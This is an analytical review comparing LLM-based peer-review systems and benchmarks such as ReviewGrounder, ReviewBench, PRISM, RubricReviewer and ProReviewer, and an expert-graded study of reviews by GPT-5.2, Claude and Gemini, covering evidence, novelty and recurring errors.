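ReviewGrounder has the highest total on ReviewBench but averages only 0.91 out of 2 for comparative analysis, its lowest score on the seven positive dimensions. Its next lowest is 1.33, for completeness. Most other systems score lowest on evidence, where ReviewGrounder averages 1.48, so whatever improved its evidence did much less for its comparisons.

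An average of 0.91 means between 45 and 91 percent of its reviews earned points for comparison, and at most 45 percent got full marks.

One likely reason is that reviewers can choose which weaknesses to raise, but not which baselines a comparison should cover. A reviewer of SqueezeLLM with a well-supported complaint about Eq. 4 can cite that equation and not mention other weaknesses. The checklist for comparative analysis, however, names four competing methods. If each counts as a key point, a review that correctly discusses only GPTQ covers a quarter of them, which is too few for a score of 1.

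ReviewGrounder's prompts suggest another reason. One step checks the draft review against the paper's method, and another checks it against the results. Both propose changes and label each one with the dimension it should improve. The labels include evidence-based critique but not comparative analysis. A final step then rewrites the review, with instructions to improve comparative analysis using summaries of papers from a literature search, even though a review's score on that dimension depends mostly on knowledge of the paper itself.

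Its review of the SEA attention paper says that the paper's "comparative positioning could be richer" and suggests a comparison with two other efficient attention methods, SLA and SPARSEK. Both appeared after ICLR 2024 had accepted SEA. The search covers papers from 2023 onward, and Li and colleagues don't mention a cut-off at the date of submission. The suggestion could help someone extending SEA today, but it is not a fair criticism of the original submission.

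### Reading the results helped more than searching the literature

When Li and colleagues removed the literature search from ReviewGrounder and reran the benchmark, its total score fell only slightly, from 10.77 to 10.66 out of 14. Even if the whole drop came from comparative analysis, ReviewGrounder would still score about 0.79 on that dimension, more than twice GPT-4.1's 0.34.

In a second test, on 500 papers, they kept every step but gave one at a time to a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B.

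| Step given to the weaker model | Comparative analysis | Results interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.43 | 10.74 |
| Summarising papers | 0.89 | 1.36 | 10.58 |
| Checking the method | 0.82 | 1.41 | 10.38 |
| Checking the results | 0.76 | 1.18 | 10.23 |

The comparison score fell most when the weaker model checked the results, from 0.85 to 0.76. This fits the dimension's definition, since a paper's comparisons with its baselines are mostly in its results tables. The score rose slightly when the weaker model summarised papers. That is probably the step that summarises the search results, the only summarising step in the published prompts.

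These differences are small. An average drop of 0.086 points across 500 reviews is 43 points in total. Li and colleagues give no margins of error.

Another of their results fits poorly with the table. When they removed the results step altogether, the score for core contribution accuracy fell from 1.85 to 1.05, while results interpretation hardly changed. With the weaker model, it was the other way round. They do not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear which dimensions the step improves.

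The literature search may still help a little, since Li and colleagues report that comparative analysis got worse when they ranked and kept five papers instead of ten. But the search is clearly not enough without a capable model. When Qwen3-8B carried out every step after the first draft, including those that use the search results, the comparison score was only 0.20.

### Models rarely object that a paper is not new

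ReviewBench has no separate dimension for novelty, but *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reviewers raise it. The study used 676 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2024. It included only rejected papers because the conference's review site offers only the final version of accepted ones, which may already fix the problems that reviewers found.

The human strengths and weaknesses came from each paper's *meta-review*, the summary in which an area chair explains the decision, with details added from the individual reviews. The model o3-mini then gave every point two labels:

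- **Target:** the part of the work it concerns, such as the method, the experiments or the treatment of prior research
- **Aspect:** the quality it judges, which is novelty, impact, validity or clarity, unless the point is too general for any of these

On a sample of 327 points, these labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for targets and 0.79 for aspects (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

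Shin and colleagues had eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, review the same papers. They used the F1 score to compare the models' labels with the human ones. The average F1 was 0.126 for novelty as a weakness, but GPT-4o scored 0.65 for novelty as a strength. The models could evidently discuss novelty, but they seldom criticized a paper for lacking it.

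They also rarely criticised a paper's treatment of earlier research. For papers where the human meta-review made a given kind of criticism, the table shows how often each model did too.

| Model | Criticism of the experiments | Criticism of the treatment of prior research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 7% |
| o1 | 94% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87% | 4% |

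In this scheme, a complaint about missing baselines counts as criticism of the experiments, and a complaint that the method only extends earlier work counts as criticism of its novelty. The models therefore often criticized the experiments, which include the paper's comparisons, but rarely questioned whether the idea was new.

The models' high scores for experiments are less impressive than they look. When the models criticised a paper's experiments, the human reviewers had also done so about 75 percent of the time. If the human reviewers criticised the experiments in the same share of all the papers, a program that criticised every paper's experiments without reading any would have an F1 of 0.86, compared with the models' average of 0.835.

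Shin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human reviews. The resulting model raised novelty as a weakness about as often as human reviewers did. Of all the systems in the study, its overall mix of topics was closest to theirs, but it agreed with them least on individual papers. Its F1 across all topics was 0.306, compared with 0.348 for ordinary GPT-4o. The model seems to have learned how often reviewers complain about each topic without learning which papers deserve the complaint.

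The study has limits. The prompt asked for a critical and constructive review without mentioning novelty, and the researchers did not try other prompts. They gave each point only one aspect label, so a doubt about novelty inside a longer complaint about validity would not count toward novelty. The human meta-reviews may contain unfair objections to novelty. Still, all eight models showed the same pattern, including those trained to reason at length before answering. Shin and colleagues suggest that judging novelty requires information from outside the paper, which none of these models could look up.

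### Searching for earlier work

Several newer systems do look up earlier work. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) argues that most LLM reviewers comment on novelty only because the reviews in their training data did. Its own system extracts a submission's content, finds and ranks related papers, and then assesses novelty in a structured form. The researchers compared these assessments with statements about novelty from human reviews.

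*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system whose reports cite the earlier papers behind each judgment, so readers can check it. Its developers published reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions but left a systematic evaluation for later. *NoveltyScope* (2026) also starts with a search. It compares the submission's tasks and contributions with those of the papers it finds, then uses four scoring roles to choose one of five novelty labels.

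When Shin and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no suitable benchmark for this task. *NovBench* (2026) now offers one for language models.

A search gives a model something to cite, but it can easily miss the paper that matters. Loc and colleagues checked this for PRISM, which searches Semantic Scholar, the same database that ReviewGrounder uses. They report three problems:

- The search found only 34 percent of the works that reviewers had cited.
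- Experts judged the evidence it returned sufficient for only 17 percent of the statements about novelty.
- For 56 to 70 percent of the reviews, the results included the very paper under review.

These figures are for PRISM's search, and a better search might do well. But they show why citing related work is weak evidence that an idea is new. If the search misses the one paper that already contains the idea, the submission will look original, and the report will still list real sources.

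### Why some systems match humans on PRISM's novelty score

PRISM seems to contradict Shin and colleagues' results, since several LLM reviewers do as well as humans on its novelty score. Loc and colleagues used a revised version of the benchmark to score reviews of 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. On novelty, the fine-tuned model SEA scored 0.854 and TreeReview 0.813, compared with 0.802 for humans and 0.800 for Reviewer2.

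The two studies measure different things. Shin and colleagues check whether a review raises novelty as a weakness when human experts did. PRISM scores only the statements about novelty that a review contains, so a reviewer's score doesn't drop for failing to mention that an idea is unoriginal.

PRISM also makes praise easier to support than criticism. As Loc and colleagues explain, a claim that a paper is new counts as supported if the search finds nothing very similar, but a claim that it is not new gets full support only if the search finds a specific paper that anticipates it.

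An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose seven of ten papers are new and three repeat earlier work, and the search finds the earlier work for only one of the three. For simplicity, each supported statement gets +2 and each unsupported one −2. The last column gives the average on PRISM's 0-to-1 scale.

| Reviewer | Supported | Unsupported | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
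| Calls all ten papers new | 9 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| Judges all ten correctly | 8 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The reviewer who praises everything beats the one who is always right.

The results fit this explanation. SEA scored highest and again called papers novel far more often than humans did. DeepReview is the only one of the five systems that searches the literature, and it scored lowest, at 0.769. It also called work novel least often, in 41 percent of its statements, compared with 62 percent for humans. Loc and colleagues likewise attribute the LLM reviewers' well-supported claims to a tendency to endorse novelty and make claims that are easy to verify, rather than to human-level judgment.

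The ranking on this measure is also fragile. SEA came first with all three LLM judges that Loc and colleagues tried. However, when experts checked the statements the main judge had extracted, only 42 percent were valid novelty claims. Removing the invalid ones changed the order of the reviewers considerably.

Newer models do not automatically score higher. On a subset of 60 papers, Loc and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B with a single prompt and no search. It scored 0.775, the lowest of any reviewer on that subset.

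Human reviews scored about 0.05 higher on novelty for accepted papers than for rejected ones, while none of the five automated systems showed a significant difference. This may be because human reviewers object to the novelty of rejected papers more often, and PRISM's search has trouble confirming those objections. If so, human reviews score lower on rejected papers partly because they include the criticism that Shin and colleagues found missing from the models' reviews.

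## What raises the scores for evidence?

ReviewGrounder, which Li and colleagues built alongside ReviewBench, averages 1.48 out of 2 for evidence-based critique. The next best system, DeepReviewer-14B, averages 0.35. Li and colleagues attribute the higher score to dividing reviewing into steps, but ReviewGrounder also uses a much larger model than DeepReviewer-14B and is explicitly told to cite evidence.

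### How ReviewGrounder works

ReviewGrounder has five parts. The first runs on a version of Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, and the other four run on GPT-OSS-120B.

1. **Drafter.** The Phi-4 model, fine-tuned on ICLR reviews, reads the paper and writes a complete first review.
2. **Literature searcher.** It writes three to five search phrases, looks for related papers and keeps the ten most relevant. It then summarises each paper's methods and findings and how they relate to the submission.
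3. **Insight miner.** This part checks the draft's statements about the method. It lists the paper's contributions and assumptions with their locations, marks statements in the draft that are wrong, missing or vague, and suggests replacements.
4. **Result analyzer.** It does the same for datasets, baselines, measurements and results.
5. **Aggregator.** This is the final writer. It receives the paper, the draft and all the reports, and revises the draft.

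The final writer must anchor every major criticism in evidence and turn any criticism it finds no support for into a question or a request for clarification. Similarly, when the two checking modules cannot find something in the text, they must record that they did not find it rather than conclude that the paper lacks it.

These rules should reduce false claims of absence. Suppose a draft review of SqueezeLLM misses the paper's comparison with SpQR and says there is none. A final writer that also misses it should ask the authors how the two methods compare. The question would waste a little of the authors' time, but it would not be a false statement.

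The final writer also has instructions to keep most of the draft's wording, and to keep its ratings unless the text changes substantially. ReviewGrounder predicts human ratings slightly better than DeepReviewer-14B, with an average error of 0.86 points compared with 0.90. That advantage probably comes mostly from the drafter.

### Where the gain comes from

ReviewGrounder's total is 2.87 points higher than DeepReviewer-14B's. Evidence accounts for 39 percent of the difference.

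| Dimension | DeepReviewer-14B | ReviewGrounder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based critique | 0.35 | 1.48 | 1.13 |
| Results interpretation | 0.65 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Comparative analysis | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Critique clarity | 1.68 | 1.92 | 0.24 |
| Core contribution accuracy | 1.63 | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| False or contradictory claims | −0.19 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Completeness coverage | 1.29 | 1.33 | 0.04 |
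| Constructive tone | 1.99 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| Total | 7.90 | 10.77 | 2.87 |

ReviewGrounder's average of 1.48 means at least 74 percent of its reviews earned points for evidence, and at least 48 percent got full marks. On papers from other conferences, the system's total score was 10.39, compared with 6.94 for the drafter alone.

The judge still found false claims in more of ReviewGrounder's reviews (6 to 12 percent) than GPT-4.1's (2 to 4 percent), perhaps because ReviewGrounder's reviews contain many more statements that a judge can check.

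To see which parts matter, Li and colleagues removed the searcher and the two checking modules one at a time. They also tried smaller drafters.

| Version | Total |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.77 |
| Without the literature searcher | 10.66 |
| Without the insight miner | 10.65 |
| Without the result analyzer | 10.02 |
| With a 4-billion-parameter drafter (Qwen3-4B) | 10.64 |
| With a 7-billion-parameter drafter (Phi-4-7B) | 10.59 |

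(The paper's appendix gives 10.09 for the version without the result analyzer.)

The drops from the three removals add up to 0.98 points, much less than the system's lead of about 2.5 points over its own drafter. So most of the improvement remains when any one module is removed. The modules may overlap, since both checking modules supply evidence anchors. Or the final writer may account for most of the improvement, because it has the full paper and could add anchors without any reports. Li and colleagues did not test a version with only the drafter and the final writer.

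The 500-paper test in which Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, took over single steps suggests that the evidence score depends on which model writes the final review. The score fell from 1.48 to 1.37 when Qwen3-8B checked the method, and to 1.43 when it checked the results or summarised papers. When it carried out every step after the draft, the score fell to 0.15. The final writing is the main step that Li and colleagues never gave to Qwen3-8B on its own.

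### Pipeline, model or instruction?

The evidence score depends far more on which model works on the review after the draft than on which model writes the draft. The table gives the evidence score for each combination, with the total in brackets.

| Drafter | Later steps on Qwen3-8B | Later steps on GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-7B | 0.10 (6.23) | 1.37 (10.59) |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.15 (6.59) | 1.48 (10.77) |

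A larger drafter adds about 0.1 points or less for evidence, while a larger model in the later steps adds about 1.3.

With Qwen3-8B, the same pipeline and instructions score 6.59 in total, below DeepReviewer-14B's 7.90. The drafter alone scored 7.78 in the test with single-review checklists, so the weaker model probably made the drafts worse.

Li and colleagues' smallest version scores substantially higher than the GPT-4o versions of AgentReview and the AI Scientist, but more than a point lower than either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B writing in one pass. Their claim that even this version substantially outperforms "strong single-model baselines" therefore holds for the two systems they name, but not for these two models.

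These results show that the pipeline needs a capable model. Li and colleagues never tested GPT-OSS-120B as a one-pass reviewer, so we don't know how much of the score comes from the model alone. GPT-OSS-120B is also the benchmark's judge. The final writer's prompt lists the benchmark's eight general dimensions, though not the paper's checklist, and Li and colleagues do not report giving this list to the other systems.

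One could distinguish between these explanations by having GPT-OSS-120B review the same papers in one pass, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that includes the eight dimensions and the rule about anchors. If reviews from the second prompt scored about 1.4 for evidence, the extra steps would add little. If they scored about 0.1, like GPT-4.1's, the extra steps would be essential.

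### Asking for evidence in a single prompt

In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the instruction by itself, although they used other models and measures. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 review ICLR and NeurIPS papers. In their ordinary prompt, they asked for strengths, weaknesses and comments from a strict reviewer. In a revised prompt, they set the number of points, asked for details such as equations and figures, and encouraged human-sounding phrases such as "I might be missing...".

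They then separated the two parts of the revised prompt. The structure-only version requires the model to point to a section, figure, table, equation or experimental detail for every weakness, much like the rule for ReviewGrounder's final writer. The style-only version keeps the human-sounding phrases and tells the model not to force such references.

| Prompt | Specificity | Actionability | Faithfulness |
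|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.0 | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| Revised | 41.8 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| Structure only | 47.4 | 7.6 | 0.50 |
| Style only | 7.2 | 6.0 | 0.77 |

Specificity measures a review's references to the paper, and faithfulness measures whether evidence supports the review's claims. The structure-only prompt tripled specificity without a pipeline, so a large part of ReviewGrounder's gain could come from its instructions.

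But faithfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.50, a small drop given that scores under the ordinary prompt had a standard deviation of 0.19. The style-only reviews had the fewest references and the highest faithfulness, probably because vague statements are less likely to be wrong.

A second check by Chen and colleagues gave a more favourable result. They took ten claims from each review of 40 papers and labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify.

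| Prompt | Supported | Unsupported | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Revised | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Revised, with keywords from human reviews | 70% | 12% | 18% |

A drop in vague claims accounts for only part of the improvement. Among the claims that could be verified, the unsupported share fell from 30 percent to 22 percent with the revised prompt, and to 14 percent with the keywords. Chen and colleagues do not explain why this check and the faithfulness score move in different directions.

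Three annotators also rated 160 reviews, four for each of 40 papers, without knowing who or what had written them. Human reviews averaged 7.1 out of 10, reviews from the revised prompt 6.7, and reviews from the ordinary prompt 5.4. The annotators separately compared the four reviews of each paper. They chose the revised-prompt review as the most specific 45 percent of the time and the human one 31 percent. They chose the human review as the most faithful 43 percent of the time, the revised-prompt one 27 percent, and the ordinary-prompt one 15 percent.

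Adding retrieved text to the revised prompt lowered the average rating to 5.9 and cut specificity from 41.8 to 19.2. The retrieved texts were human reviews of other papers, so they could show a model how reviewers write but contained no evidence about the paper under review.

### Covering more questions

*RubricReviewer* first draws up a list of criteria for the paper, such as whether the method is new enough, and then judges the paper on each one. Agents running on GPT-5.2 search the literature and draft the judgments, and a version of Phi-4 fine-tuned on human reviews writes the final ones.

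Forty general criteria, distilled from thousands of human reviews, apply to every paper. The system adds criteria from published reviews of the works that the paper cites and writes others specifically for the paper. The average list has 54 criteria, compared with 10 in a one-pass review by GPT-5.2.

The evaluation measures agreement with human reviewers, not evidence. The last column below is the second percentage divided by the first. It shows how often a system agreed with the human reviewers when it addressed one of their criteria.

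| System | Human criteria addressed | Same verdict, overlapping reasons | Agreement when addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 34.3% | 14.6% | 43% |
| ReviewGrounder, with GPT-5.2 | 39.5% | 16.5% | 42% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-5.2 | 38.4% | 22.5% | 59% |
| DeepReviewer, 14B | 44.0% | 21.3% | 48% |
| RubricReviewer | 80.5% | 38.4% | 48% |

RubricReviewer's advantage is mostly in coverage. It addresses about twice as many of the human criteria as the other systems, but it does not agree with human reviewers more often on the criteria it addresses. The additional criteria may be harder to judge, which would put it at some disadvantage in the comparison of agreement.

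Removing parts of the system leads to the same conclusion. Removing the 40 general criteria lowered coverage from 80.5 to 25.1 percent. Removing either the criteria written for the paper or those taken from reviews of cited works lowered it by about 2 points. When the fine-tuned model wrote its review without a list of criteria, the share with the same verdict and overlapping reasons fell from 38.4 to 27.8 percent. Removing the agents' draft judgments and the evidence they had gathered lowered that share only to 37.2 percent.

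The table also provides an outside test of ReviewGrounder, although a competing group ran it. ReviewGrounder is far ahead of DeepReviewer-14B on ReviewBench, but in this table it is behind DeepReviewer-14B and barely better than plain GPT-5.2. This doesn't contradict the gain in evidence, but it suggests that adding anchors to criticisms did little to bring the system's judgments closer to those of human reviewers.

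### Free-form guidance and points

A list of criteria can also make a model's ratings worse if the model has to add up points. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, gave three open models different guidelines for rating 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions. Some were official conference guidelines. Others came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which turned recurring points in 30 human reviews into a checklist of good and bad features.

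The models used this checklist in two ways. In the free-form version, they read it and chose a rating from 1 to 10. In the rubric version, they added a point for each good feature, subtracted one for each bad feature, and converted the total to the same scale. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's rating and the human rating. The checklist results are for the checklist based on the highest-quality reviews.

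| Model | No guidelines | NeurIPS guidelines | Checklist, free-form | Checklist, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.07 | 3.22 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 | 3.13 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 | 3.48 | 4.57 |

The points system increased the error by more than a point for every model. One likely reason is that every feature has the same weight. Suppose a checklist has ten good and ten bad features, and a paper has nine of the good ones and one of the bad. Its total is 8 on a range from −10 to 10, which converts to a rating of 9.1, even if the bad feature is a false central theorem, for which most reviewers would reject the paper.

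The official NeurIPS guidelines worked best, but the errors rose to between 3.08 and 3.32 when the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them as short instructions. Qwen3-30B-A3B did slightly worse with one of the three official guidelines than with no guidelines, although the paper states that guidelines consistently reduced the error.

These results are about ratings, so they do not show that a rubric weakens the evidence in a review's text. They also fit RubricReviewer's results. Its fine-tuned model reads all the separate judgments, then chooses a rating freely. The model's average error was 0.87 points, the lowest in that study.

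### Better judgement or more citations?

An anchor can be accurate without proving the criticism. ReviewGrounder's review of the SEA attention paper lists seven weaknesses, at least five of which are claims that the paper omits some information or experiment. One is that the paper does not report the cost of adapting an existing model, and its anchor is Section 3.3, which describes how to do the adaptation. The anchor shows where the subject comes up, but a reader has to check the rest of the paper to confirm that the cost is missing.

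A review can also cite a passage that is itself false. Li and colleagues inserted fabricated claims, such as invented record results, into 100 papers. ReviewGrounder's score for evidence fell only from 1.63 to 1.50, but its score for false claims worsened from −0.17 to −0.41.

Manual checks of a system that searches the literature show a similar gap between citing something and being right. *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a paper into passages with known locations, searches for outside evidence on each, and labels how strongly that evidence supports or contradicts the passage. Without the search and labels, its evidence score from LLM judges fell from 8.35 to 6.88 out of 10. Annotators who examined reviews of 50 papers could trace 90 percent of the comments to a passage or source, but found support for only 82 percent of the individual factual claims. For a smaller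 model trained to imitate the system, the figures were 81 and 75 percent.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) provides better evidence about judgement. Its agentic reviewer keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes as it reads. It uses the log to decide what to read next, and can change a claim's status from "supported" to "weak" when it finds contrary results. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, and the system rejects any that do not.

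ProReviewer's comparisons also separate the effect of the method from that of the model more clearly than ReviewGrounder's do. Using a model with 397 billion parameters, ProReviewer averaged 0.60 across four review qualities and the accuracy of its rating, compared with 0.55 for the best rival on the same model. A trained version with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.57, compared with 0.49 for a rival with the same starting model, training stages and rewards. This smaller version scored nearly as high as TreeReview running on the 397-billion-parameter model for showing where a problem occurs (0.64 versus 0.66), but well below it for justifying its criticisms (0.40 versus 0.51).

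In a human audit, the cited log entries supported 98.3 percent of the points in ProReviewer's reviews, but only 87.2 percent of those entries were faithful to the paper. A criticism can therefore be supported by the log and still be wrong about the paper. If a criticism cites three entries and errors are independent, the chance that all three are faithful is 0.872³, or about 66 percent.

Fang and colleagues then tested ProReviewer on papers with deliberately inserted logical errors, which extra citations alone would not help it find. In its final reviews, it identified 27 percent of the errors, compared with 21 percent for the best rival. This suggests that its way of reading improves judgement somewhat.

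## What do scientists find when they grade each criticism?

Most of the scores so far come from LLM judges and concern machine learning papers. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours grading individual criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The papers appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. Of all 82 papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences.

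The journals had published the human reviews of all 82 papers. The authors had posted their manuscripts online before review, so human and AI reviewers judged the same version. For each paper, the study used first-round reviews from up to three human reviewers and one review each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The reviews contained 2,960 *review items* in total, each a single criticism of one aspect of a paper.

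### Three questions in a fixed order

The scientists answered up to three questions about each item:

1. **Is it correct?** The main point must be entirely correct and clearly stated. If there is any slight doubt, the answer is no.
2. **Is it significant?** Scientists answered this only for correct items. An item scores 2 if it would help improve the paper, 1 if it is marginal (a typo, for example), and 0 if the review would be better without it.
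3. **Is the evidence sufficient?** Scientists answered this only for correct items that scored at least 1 for significance. Either evidence or concrete reasoning can support the main point.

A reviewer can therefore pass the evidence question with a good argument but no evidence anchor. This helps explain why human reviewers, who did not have to quote anything, scored about 90 percent.

Scientists grade an item's evidence only if they judged the item correct. In a review of a paper on air pollution in China, for example, Claude quoted a sentence about the paper's use of climate models and objected that the paper had not corrected a known bias in those models. The paper describes the correction in Equation 5. On ReviewBench, a review can lose all its points for evidence because of a mistake like this. Here the mistake lowers the correctness score, and the item doesn't count toward the evidence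 score.

### How the models worked

All three models worked as agents that could open the paper's files, run commands, and search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that might show the published paper or its reviews. Unlike one-pass reviewers, the agents had a to-do list with steps for drafting possible criticisms, examining the code, looking up related work, and checking each criticism before including it.

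The prompt limited the models to five items per paper, in order of importance. For each item, they had to include quotations from the paper, its code or other literature, and comment on each quotation. They were also warned that experts would check their claims, and told to leave out minor issues.

Some criticisms were possible only because the AI reviewers had access to files as well as the paper's text. One paper described a wireless health monitor that takes up to 800 measurements per second. Gemini quoted that claim alongside a line of the authors' code that makes the device wait 500 milliseconds between measurements, which limits it to about two per second. The expert said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that the paper's core data would be wrong if the code was right.

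Experts praised the models' code reading in 28 comments and their attention to statistics and methods in 45.

### Better evidence, but more mistakes

After grading a paper's items, the scientist chose the best and worst human reviewers overall. The table compares the models with both groups. The last column gives the share of items that were correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence. All figures are averages over papers.

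| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude did slightly better than the top-rated human on evidence, and Gemini did about as well, but all three models were correct less often. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead over the top-rated human in the share of items that passed all three tests.

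These evidence scores are far above GPT-4.1's average of 0.11 out of 2 on ReviewBench, but the difference doesn't measure progress between models because the tools, instructions, papers and definition of evidence also changed.

The next table follows the items through the three questions. It counts ratings, and two scientists rated the items for 27 of the papers, so some items appear twice.

| Reviewer | All ratings | Correct | Correct and at least marginally significant | Also with sufficient evidence | Share of all ratings |
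|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 | 354 | 345 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 | 367 | 359 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 | 354 | 325 | 71% |
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 1,066 | 900 | 837 | 73% |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 716 | 484 | 427 | 51% |

The study's evidence score for GPT-5.2 is 345 out of 354, which leaves out items judged incorrect or insignificant. The last column more harshly counts those items as unsupported, which makes the score 345 out of 442. GPT-5.2 leads the top-rated human by about 5 percentage points on either measure. It loses more items for being incorrect, while the human loses more for being insignificant.

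The evidence test barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's items that passed all three tests, because 259 of its 260 ratings with a 2 for significance also had sufficient evidence. Its lead therefore comes from significance. That comparison is uneven because human reviewers often included small corrections and averaged 8.8 items per review, while the models had instructions to report only major problems and averaged 4.2.

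Kim and colleagues say the five-item limit held the models to a stricter standard, but it may have made high scores easier, since a short list of major problems has little room for trivial ones. Top-rated humans had a lower pass rate, but they received 544 ratings that passed all three tests, about twice GPT-5.2's 259.

The scientists also judged the models less favourably when they rated whole reviews. They rated GPT-5.2 as equal to or better than the top-rated human in 48.6 percent of cases, Claude in 32.1 percent and Gemini in 30.3 percent. (These figures appear in both the paper's table and the project page, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, but the paper's text swaps those for Claude and Gemini.) The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, so their attitudes to AI could have raised or lowered their ratings.

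"Incorrect" also has a broad meaning in this study. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which tests automatic fact-checking on a benchmark built from the study's ratings, reports that many of the comments experts marked incorrect contain errors of judgement rather than factual errors. In one case, an expert accepted Claude's claims but marked the item incorrect because its evidence came from an article published two years after the manuscript.

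### Sixteen recurring weaknesses

The scientists could add comments in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the models' failings into 16 categories:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Does not know the subfield's conventions | 54 |
| Makes harsh, out-of-scope or unrealistic demands | 46 |
| Calls something missing that is in the paper | 37 |
| Repeats what the other AI reviewers wrote | 28 |
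| Is vague, wordy or gives no recommendation | 24 |
| Raises a trivial point | 16 |
| Misunderstands a technical term | 13 |
| Cites evidence from after the manuscript | 9 |
| Exaggerates small mismatches between code and text | 9 |
| Criticises a limitation the authors already acknowledge | 6 |
| Misreads a figure or caption | 6 |
| Misquotes the paper or invents a quotation | 5 |
| Overlooks supplementary material | 3 |
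| Ignores the authors' earlier work, which they cite | 2 |
| Misreads a table | 1 |
| Cannot analyse figures | 1 |

These are counts of comments, not error rates. The experts chose when to comment, and sometimes two of them commented on the same item.

The study's abstract describes these as weaknesses that humans do not share, but the 16 categories cover only comments about AI reviews. One expert noted that a human reviewer, like Gemini, had failed to read the earlier work that a paper cited.

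**Subfield conventions.** GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but the expert explained that CERN keeps this information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. In an ecology paper, Claude criticised statistical models because their main variables explained only 5 to 36 percent of the variation in the data. The expert replied that 36 percent is impressive in ecology.

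Some of these criticisms may still be useful. The ecology paper used its models to project species losses of up to 89 percent, so a question about uncertainty seems fair even if the models are good by the field's standards. In another comment in this category, a scientist objects that an AI reviewer focused on statistical rigour, which machine learning researchers supposedly no longer care much about, but an outsider's criticism could be valuable there.

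**Inflated issues.** Claude objected that a study of brain disorders relied on gene data from healthy donors. The expert agreed this was accurate but saw no realistic way for the authors to fix it. In another review, one of GPT-5.2's items was about an apparent typo in a figure caption, 1000 instead of 100. Harsh demands, trivial points and exaggerated code mismatches add up to 71 comments, more than any single category.

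Later evidence suggests that harshness depends a good deal on the model. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports on four LLMs that reviewed 200 articles already published in leading journals. About three quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but the share for individual models ranged from 17.5 to 100 percent. Hamroun also added one serious flaw to each manuscript, and the models detected between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of these flaws.

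**False claims of absence.** Gemini wrote that a paper on a powerful MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but not under a separate heading. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to limited memory: when an agent's record of its work gets too long, the software replaces the earlier parts with a summary, which can lose details.

The full list of comments gives this explanation little support. Claude could take in about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, compared with about a million for the other two models. If this limit were the main cause, Claude should have made the most false claims of absence. But 15 of the 37 comments were about Gemini, 13 about Claude and 9 about GPT-5.2. This check is rough because the numbers are small and the software also used the same threshold for all three models when summarising earlier steps.

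A few of the 37 comments may result from faulty input. GPT-5.2 reported that a paper's data files were missing, and one of the two experts found that the files in the supplied folder were empty, although complete versions were available online. In another case, an expert suspected that Gemini had never received a paper's methods section.

**Figures and tables.** Experts rarely reported misread figures or tables. In one example, Claude gave a paper's best threshold as 0.4, although the figure shows a peak at 0.3. In the only comment about a table, the expert thought a typo in the table might have caused the misreading. The low counts are encouraging, but they do not measure how often the models relied on a figure.

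Requiring quotations did not always make the models quote accurately. One expert found that Gemini had misquoted a paper and then criticised the authors for the misquoted claim. Only five comments fall into this category, but the error is serious because a quotation makes a criticism look already checked.

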